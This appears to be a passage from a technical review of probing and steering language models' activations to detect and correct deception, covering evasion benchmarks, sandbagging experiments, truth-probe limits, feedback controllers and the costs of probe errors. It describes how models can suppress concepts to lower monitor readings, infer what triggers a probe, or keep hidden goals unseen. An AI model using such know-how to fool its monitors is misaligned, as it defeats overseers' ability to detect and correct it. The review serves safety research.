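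The benchmark combines six measures. They cover raising a concept, lowering it, setting its strength, placing it in a chosen part of the sentence, sustaining it across all types of word, and confining it to a chosen layer. Each measure becomes a number $p$ that is 0.5 at chance and 1 at full control, and the overall score amounts to

$$S = 2\,(p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4 p_5 p_6)^{1/6} - 1$$

Scores across 25 open models ranged from 0.059 to 0.538 and showed no trend with size. Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest and oldest models, scored highest, while two GPT-OSS models scored far below most of the others. Control was strongest in the deeper half of the network. No model could confine a concept to a chosen layer, and most could barely push one below its normal level. A model with full marks on the other four measures and zero on the measures of these two abilities would score 0.59, so Llama's 0.538 is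 close to the practical maximum. The scores are partly relative, since full control on three of the measures is defined by the best result among the models tested.

Control grew during ordinary training, although that training was not designed to increase it. In two Olmo models, the control score was between 0.09 and 0.23 early in pretraining and about 0.38 at the end of pretraining, then rose to 0.40 and 0.42 after the final training stages.

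Instructing a model to suppress a concept lowered detection by every type of monitor that Kowalski and colleagues tested. They caution that the concepts are simple and safe, and that the instructions appear openly in the prompt, where an ordinary text monitor would detect them. Copying a sentence also doesn't require thinking about bread, whereas a model that is lying may need to keep track of the truth to lie consistently, which could make the relevant activations harder to suppress.

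A separate replication supports this distinction, finding the basic effect in all 14 models tested, from 0.3 to 235 billion parameters, again with no clear trend in size. The researchers then told two of these models, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, to underperform deliberately on questions about hazardous knowledge and to hide this from a deception probe of the Goldowsky-Dill type. The models kept underperforming, but the probe's performance at every layer either improved or stayed the same within noise. This test is closer to the real concern than one that has a model think about bread, but two models and one kind of probe are a small sample.

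In *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs*, Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) showed models a score computed from their own activations after every turn and tested whether they could raise or lower it. When models could choose their own sentences, some moved the score by up to 24 points on a 100-point scale. But sentences written for them by other models moved it about as much, so the task didn't require special access to one's own activations. With the sentence fixed, only three of ten models showed any control, and their scores when told to raise it and when told to lower it ended at most about 2 points apart. When the score came from monitors for deception and five other concepts, no model learned to lower it, and one learned to raise it slightly.

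One critic also questioned what the benchmark measures, suggesting that a model told to think about bread may just be representing its instructions, with "bread" stored as a side topic and "4 out of 4" as the requested strength. A model told to avoid bread might likewise store "avoid bread" in a form that the bread direction doesn't pick up. One of the benchmark's authors replied that this kind of response to instructions is within the spirit of what they wanted to measure. The effect appears even in models with under a billion parameters, which favours a simple mechanism over deliberate self-monitoring. A monitor would miss the signal under either explanation, but the difference matters for predicting whether a model would do this unprompted, which none of these experiments tested.

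### Limits in principle

Some limits would remain even with perfect data and a fixed model. *Truth is not a direction* (Jansma, 2026) adapts Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently expressive language can't contain its own complete definition of truth. A truth probe can't correctly score the sentence "The truth probe's score for this sentence evaluates to FALSE." If the sentence is true, the probe must output FALSE, and if it is false, the probe must output TRUE, so the probe is wrong either way. No probe, linear or not, can therefore correctly classify every sentence in a language that can describe the probe.

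Graded truth scores work for some sentences that refer to their own truth, but not all. For "This sentence is not true", a score of $x$ is consistent if $x = 1 - x$, which gives 0.5. But "This sentence has a truth score below 0.5" has no consistent score. Any score below 0.5 makes it true, so it should score 1. A score of 0.5 or more makes it false, so it should score 0.

Jansma also built a small probe for Qwen3.5-4B that classified 94 per cent of 36 new sentences correctly. Its scores on the paradoxical sentences were erratic, but it handled harmless self-reference such as "This sentence is written in English". So the argument rules out a universal truth probe, but not one that is very accurate on ordinary statements. It also has little bearing on lie detection, where the target is whether the model believes its statement. A monitor could also set paradoxical sentences aside.

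*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) proves a more serious limit. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient probe can predict when a sufficiently complex hidden trigger will activate. It is unclear whether ordinary training would ever produce such a trigger.

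## Runtime steering when part of the state is unseen

A developer can steer a running model in three ways. *Open-loop steering* adds the same vector to every reply. *Triggered steering* adds the vector only when a probe's score $s(h)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. *Feedback steering* makes a larger correction the further the measured activation is from its target.

| Method | Change to the activation |
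|---|---|
| Open-loop | $h \to h + \alpha v$, always |
| Triggered | $h \to h + \alpha v$ if $s(h) > \tau$ |
| Feedback | $h \to h + u(h)$ |

Open-loop steering doesn't depend on a readout, but any damage the vector does affects every reply. The other two methods can leave most replies unsteered if the readings are right. They also have to act in time, which is harder when the probe reads a later layer than the one being steered. A probe that needs the whole answer can only trigger a rewrite.

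### The smallest correction that satisfies a probe

Cheng, Baroni and Amo Alonso (2024), in *Linearly Controlled Language Generation with Performative Guarantees*, introduced LiSeCo, a feedback method that keeps a probe's estimated probability of toxic text at or below a chosen limit $p$. At each layer, the probe has weights $w$ that point away from toxic text, and its probability is $1/(1+e^{w \cdot h})$. This is at most $p$ exactly when $w \cdot h \geq \ln(1/p - 1)$. If an activation already meets the condition, LiSeCo leaves it alone. Otherwise it adds the shortest vector that reaches the boundary:

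$$\theta = \frac{\ln(1/p - 1) - w \cdot h}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

Suppose $w = (3, 4)$ and $w \cdot h = -1$, so the probability of toxicity is 0.73. Lowering it to 0.1 requires raising $w \cdot h$ to 2.20, an increase of 3.20. Dividing that increase by 25, the squared length of $w$, gives a correction of 0.128 times $w$, or about (0.38, 0.51).

LiSeCo guarantees that, after the correction, the probe at that layer gives a probability of at most $p$. This holds for any linear probe, even one fitted to random labels, so it guarantees nothing about the text. LiSeCo also treats each layer separately, so the corrections are the smallest possible at each layer, but their total may not be.

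In experiments on three models, LiSeCo kept the probes' scores below $p$, as guaranteed. Lowering $p$ also reduced the share of continuations that a separate classifier judged toxic, but that share stayed below $p$ only on Mistral 7B. The rank correlation between the probes' scores and the classifier's was 0.38 on Mistral, 0.20 on Llama 3 8B and 0.06 on Pythia 6.9B. On Pythia, LiSeCo was therefore controlling a score almost unrelated to judged toxicity. The method added only 8 to 17 per cent to the time per token.

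### PID steering across layers

Many industrial machines use a PID controller, which responds to the current error (proportional), the sum of past errors (integral) and the change in the error (derivative). Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, apply the idea to a model's layers. Their error $r(k)$ is the average activation at layer $k$ on prompts with the desired behaviour minus the average on prompts with the unwanted behaviour. The steering vector is

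$$u(k) = K_p\, r(k) + K_i \sum_{j=0}^{k-1} r(j) + K_d\,\bigl(r(k) - r(k-1)\bigr)$$

Ordinary steering with a difference of means uses only the first term, which can leave a permanent error. Suppose steering halves the error at each layer, but the layer's own computation adds 0.1. The error then settles at 0.2. The second term grows while any error remains, until it cancels the constant 0.1. The second term can overshoot, and the third term reduces the overshoot.

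Nguyen and colleagues prove that, if $K_p$ is in a suitable range and the other two gains are small enough, the average error stays bounded and the second term cancels only the part of a constant disturbance that a push at the previous layer can offset. This cancellation takes several layers, and a model has only a few dozen.

The guarantee covers only an average over prompts, which is a more serious limit for safety. If steering pushes half the prompts 3 units too far and the other half 3 units too little, the average error is zero. The method also computes its vectors in advance from stored prompts and applies the same ones to every new conversation. For this reason, Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) call the method effectively open-loop in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, and that description is correct at run time.

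Nguyen and colleagues tested PID steering on Gemma 2 2B. It cut the share of toxic continuations from 4.17 to 0.51 per cent according to a classifier, and from 13.42 to 2.90 per cent according to a language model acting as judge. After steering, the judge's figure was almost six times the classifier's.

### Linear-quadratic steering

The controller that Skifstad and colleagues published in April 2026 does read each new activation. At layer $k$, it measures the activation $z_k$ along a difference-of-means direction $v_k$ of length 1 and compares the result with a target $\beta_k^*$. It then adds

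$$u_k = (\beta_k^* - v_k \cdot z_k)\, K_k v_k$$

The matrix $K_k$ comes from the linear-quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control theory. The regulator approximates each layer by its matrix of derivatives, $A_k$, so that a small deviation $\delta z_k$ from the desired path becomes $\delta z_{k+1} \approx A_k\,\delta z_k + u_k$ at the next layer. It then chooses the gains that minimise

$$\sum_k \left(\delta z_k^{\mathsf T} Q_k\, \delta z_k + u_k^{\mathsf T} R_k\, u_k\right)$$

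where $Q_k$ sets the penalty on deviations and $R_k$ the penalty on pushes. The calculation runs backwards from the last layer, so each push takes account of what later layers will do to it.

In the simplest case, the deviation is a single number $z$, one layer remains, and both penalties are 1. If the layer multiplies the deviation by $a$, the best push is $-az/2$. This is $-z$ for a layer that doubles the deviation, but only $-0.05z$ for one that shrinks it to a tenth, because that layer removes most of the deviation without a push.

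Computing the derivatives for every text would be slow, so Skifstad and colleagues reuse one set of gains. This works only if a layer's derivatives are similar across texts. In Gemma 2 2B, their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1 was about 0.8 in early and late layers for unrelated prompts. It was lower in the middle layers, at around 0.5 even for related prompts. Deception is often easiest to read from the middle layers onwards, so the approximation may be worst near the layers most useful for detecting it.

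The accompanying theorem bounds the distance between the measured feature and its target by the initial deviation, as carried forward by the layers, plus the accumulated errors of the linear approximation. The theorem requires smooth layers and activations close to the average path of the desired prompts. Its proof also assumes a controller that responds to the whole deviation from that path, whereas the controller defined by the equation for $u_k$ responds only to the part along $v_k$. Ten test runs stayed within the bound, but its constants came from sampled runs, so it isn't a true worst-case bound.

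Skifstad and colleagues also built a PID controller that reads activations live and compared the methods on toxicity. The table shows the percentage of continuations that a classifier labeled toxic.

| Model | No steering | PID, vectors fixed in advance | PID, live readings | Linear-quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 4.16 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5.14 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.12 |
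| Qwen 2.5 14B | 3.26 | 3.52 | 0.60 | 0.12 |

The linear-quadratic controller also raised Qwen 2.5 14B's combined score for truthful and informative answers from 53 to 76 per cent, while its score on a general knowledge test fell from 79 to 72 per cent. The truthfulness questions are about common misconceptions, so the result doesn't show that the controller would stop a model from lying about something it knows.

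At a given layer, the push depends on the activation only through $v_k \cdot z_k$. Two activations with the same dot product get the same push, even if one of them also encodes a hidden goal in other directions.

### What a wrong reading costs

Suppose a model writes a million replies, of which 100 are lies, and steering is applied to every reply that a probe flags. The Goldowsky-Dill probe catches 73.2 per cent of lies at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent (the corrected figure for role-played deception). At those rates it would flag about 73 of the lies, miss 27, and flag about 10,000 honest replies. Even if steering fixed every flagged lie, it would alter about 137 honest replies for each lie it fixed.

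Changing the threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The table is calculated on the assumption that the scores of lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width. It also includes a second, slower check that confirms 90 per cent of the flagged lies and clears 95 per cent of the flagged honest replies, with errors independent of the probe's.

| Policy | Lies steered | Lies missed | Honest replies altered |
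|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at 1% false positives | 73 | 27 | 10,000 |
| Higher threshold (0.1%) | 44 | 56 | 1,000 |
| Lower threshold (4.8%) | 90 | 10 | 48,000 |
| Probe at 1%, then second check | 66 | 34 | 500 |
| Lower threshold, then second check | 81 | 19 | 2,400 |

Going from 1 to 4.8 per cent catches 17 more lies and alters 38,000 more honest replies. That is worth doing only if missing a lie is at least 2,300 times as bad as altering an honest reply. Using a lower threshold followed by a second check misses fewer lies and alters fewer honest replies than the original probe. The gain would be smaller if both checks tended to flag the same honest replies.

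### Why the separation principle fails here

Engineers rarely measure the whole state of a machine. They build an estimator that tracks the state from the sensors, and a controller that treats the estimate as the truth. For a linear system with a known model, the *separation principle* allows them to design the two independently. With $\hat{x}$ for the estimate, the estimator and the controller are

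$$\hat{x}(t+1) = A\hat{x}(t) + Bu(t) + L\bigl(y(t) - C\hat{x}(t)\bigr), \qquad u(t) = -K\hat{x}(t)$$

The estimator runs a copy of the system and corrects it whenever the measurement differs from the prediction. Writing $e = x - \hat{x}$ for the estimation error, the state and the error together follow

$$\begin{pmatrix} x(t+1) \\ e(t+1) \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} A - BK & BK \\ 0 & A - LC \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} x(t) \\ e(t) \end{pmatrix}$$

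The estimation error doesn't depend on the state or the controller's actions, because the lower-left entry is zero. The eigenvalues of the whole matrix are those of $A - BK$ and $A - LC$, so a controller that is stable with perfect information stays stable when combined with an estimator whose error decays to zero. If the noise is Gaussian and the objective is quadratic, designing the best estimator and the best controller separately also gives the best combination.

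A deception probe attached to a transformer meets none of these conditions. The transformer is nonlinear, and nobody has equations for how a property such as deceptive intent changes from one token to the next. Probe errors are often systematic, so they don't average out like random noise. Most importantly, steering can cause estimation errors by producing activations unlike those the probe was fitted on.

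Suppose each unit of steering lowers the probe's reading by 1 but the property it measures by only 0.2. If both start at 5, five units of steering bring the reading to 0 and the property to 4. The estimate was exact before steering and is wrong by 4 afterwards. This can't happen in the matrix above, because the controller has no influence on the error. A developer therefore has to test a readout and a steering method together, on steered activations.

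Skifstad and colleagues' controller reads the activations directly, so it doesn't need to estimate them. But it still relies on a direction to represent toxicity or truthfulness, and that direction is the estimate most likely to be wrong.

### Hidden goals need not fade

An unseen component of the state is tolerable if the system is detectable, meaning that whatever the sensors miss dies out by itself. Some parts of a transformer's state do die out. For example, no later calculation uses the final-layer vector at an earlier position, so an error in reading it does no lasting harm.

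There is no such reason for a hidden goal to fade. The key-value cache does not decay with time, and if training has built the goal into the weights, the model can also compute it again at every token. Control theory treats a constant like this as a state component with the equation $g(t+1) = g(t)$. Its eigenvalue is exactly 1, but detectability requires less than 1 for anything unobserved, so waiting does not help if the readout misses the goal.

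### Silencing the alarm

Steering along a probe's direction is mathematically guaranteed to lower the probe's score, even if the state it is meant to detect hasn't changed. A low score from the same probe afterwards is therefore no evidence that the intervention worked.

Triggered steering can also start too late to affect the cause. If the alarm goes off at token 200, steering from token 201 onwards leaves the keys and values of the first 200 tokens unchanged, so the model can still attend to whatever it computed there.

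The scores from before each correction are more useful, because later activations should need less correction if steering has removed the cause. If the probe's score is just as high at every new token before the controller lowers it, something is still producing the signal, and a developer should treat the repeated correction as an alarm. But a falling score doesn't prove that steering worked, since the cause may have moved to a direction the probe doesn't read. A check of the finished text, or a readout at a later layer not used for steering, would be better evidence.

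### Detecting and steering dishonesty

Two recent studies tested whether one direction can both detect and correct deception, and reached opposite results. *Rift* (Nyoma, 2026) found a direction that separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.93, but subtracting it from deceptive runs of Qwen2.5-1.5B did not restore the truth in any of eight cases. Adding it to honest runs seemed to produce lies in all eight cases, but the outputs were incoherent.

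Glover, the founder of CapSen AI, reports success on larger models in *Caught and Corrected*. Glover wrote 48 scenarios that pressured a model without telling it to lie, such as selling a product with a defect. A language model graded about 6,900 replies. The difference between the mean activations for deceptive and honest replies detected deception in four models with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. To test steering, Glover added an explicit order to hide the problem. Steering raised the share of honest replies from at most 7 per cent to between 77 and 99 per cent, while an instruction in the prompt to answer honestly achieved at most 11 per cent.

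Steering worked only within a limited range of strengths. In Gemma 3 4B, a strength of 1.2 gave coherent answers, while 2.0 produced repetitive fragments about needing to cover something up. Some of the successes were also graded as more honest than they were. In one scenario, a battery loses about 40 per cent of its capacity in six months. The steered model admitted the defect instead of concealing it, but exaggerated by saying that the battery "degrades completely", and the grader gave this answer a deception score of zero.

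Glover proposes steering only when the probe fires, but the experiments tested detection and steering separately. The probe reads the answer, and a probe on the last token of the prompt did no better than chance. The system would therefore have to discard a flagged answer and generate a new one with steering. At the 88 per cent honesty rate for Llama 3.3 70B, this would correct about 64 of the 73 flagged lies in the earlier example.

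Another option is to intervene while the model is still reasoning. *The Point of No Return* (2026) locates the sentence where a model commits to a deceptive action in its written reasoning. In one game, the model is supposed to guide an explorer through a maze, and it commits to deceiving when it concludes that the longer route "seems reasonable". The method then steers selected attention heads along the average difference between honest and deceptive activations at such sentences, and samples new continuations to measure how often the model still deceives.

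A triggered system may also need different directions for detection and steering. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared methods on Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, logistic regression gave the best detector and the difference of means gave the best steering vector. For sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief), the order was reversed, partly because of the data. The paper also found that steering can change how the model perceives a situation without changing its behaviour in the same way, so a controller that succeeds by one measure may fail by the other.

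### Models that notice steering

Steering is less reliable if the model can detect it. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) fine-tuned seven models to report whether someone had added a vector to their activations and which concept it represented. On concepts absent from training, the best model reported 95.5 per cent of interventions and named the right concept in 71.2 per cent, with no false reports on unsteered runs. Before training, the seven models reported between 0 and 8.1 per cent of interventions.

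Models trained to notice steering were no better at resisting it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered five of these models towards wrong answers, they gave those answers 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the original models did. One reason is that strong steering often made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

Triggered steering could still be a problem if the model detects it. The steering vector is added only when the probe fires, so detecting it would give the model evidence about which activations trigger the probe, and the model could in principle learn to avoid them. Small corrections may be harder to detect. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero at steering strengths below 1 and above 90 per cent at a strength of 2.

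### Other responses to a doubtful reading

If a developer doubts a reading, the simplest alternative to steering is to stop the model, which works even if nobody knows how to change its behaviour. In the example of a million replies, stopping would block 73 lies and 10,000 honest replies. Blocking that many honest replies is probably too much for a chatbot, but it may be acceptable before an irreversible action such as deleting a database.

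Having a person review each alarm avoids most of those needless refusals, but at three minutes each, the roughly 10,000 alarms would take about 500 hours. The reviewer also needs evidence besides the reply, such as tool logs, because a convincing lie looks like an honest answer.

*Resampling*, which discards a flagged reply and draws another, works well against occasional lies but poorly against a fixed hidden goal. If the model lies in 30 per cent of its possible replies, and the software resamples until a reply passes the probe, the share of lies among passing replies falls to about 10 per cent. But if the model always lies about the subject, every passing reply is a lie that the probe missed. In that case, a single retry would raise the chance of a lie getting through from 27 to 46 per cent, assuming that the probe's errors are independent across attempts.

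Better readouts would help with all of these. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team now puts more of its effort into safety work that could produce benefits within about 18 months, including monitors that read a model's activations. The need is growing because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Such monitors could use the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. These are slow and sometimes include false details, so they seem better suited to checking replies flagged by a probe that uses less compute than to controlling a model token by token.

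A primary defence has to work even when the reading of the model's activations is wrong, which is the argument for restricting what the model can do. In *The Implications of Linguistic Illegibility for LLM Security*, Mickens (2026) argues that monitoring based on a model's written reasoning, or on probes for concepts defined in words, can never be completely sound. He recommends *taint tracking*, in which software marks all data the model produced and prevents it from influencing specified parts of a system. An agent could then draft a payment but not change the account number, whatever its activations contain. Taint tracking protects only the parts someone thought to specify, and it can't stop a user from believing a false answer.
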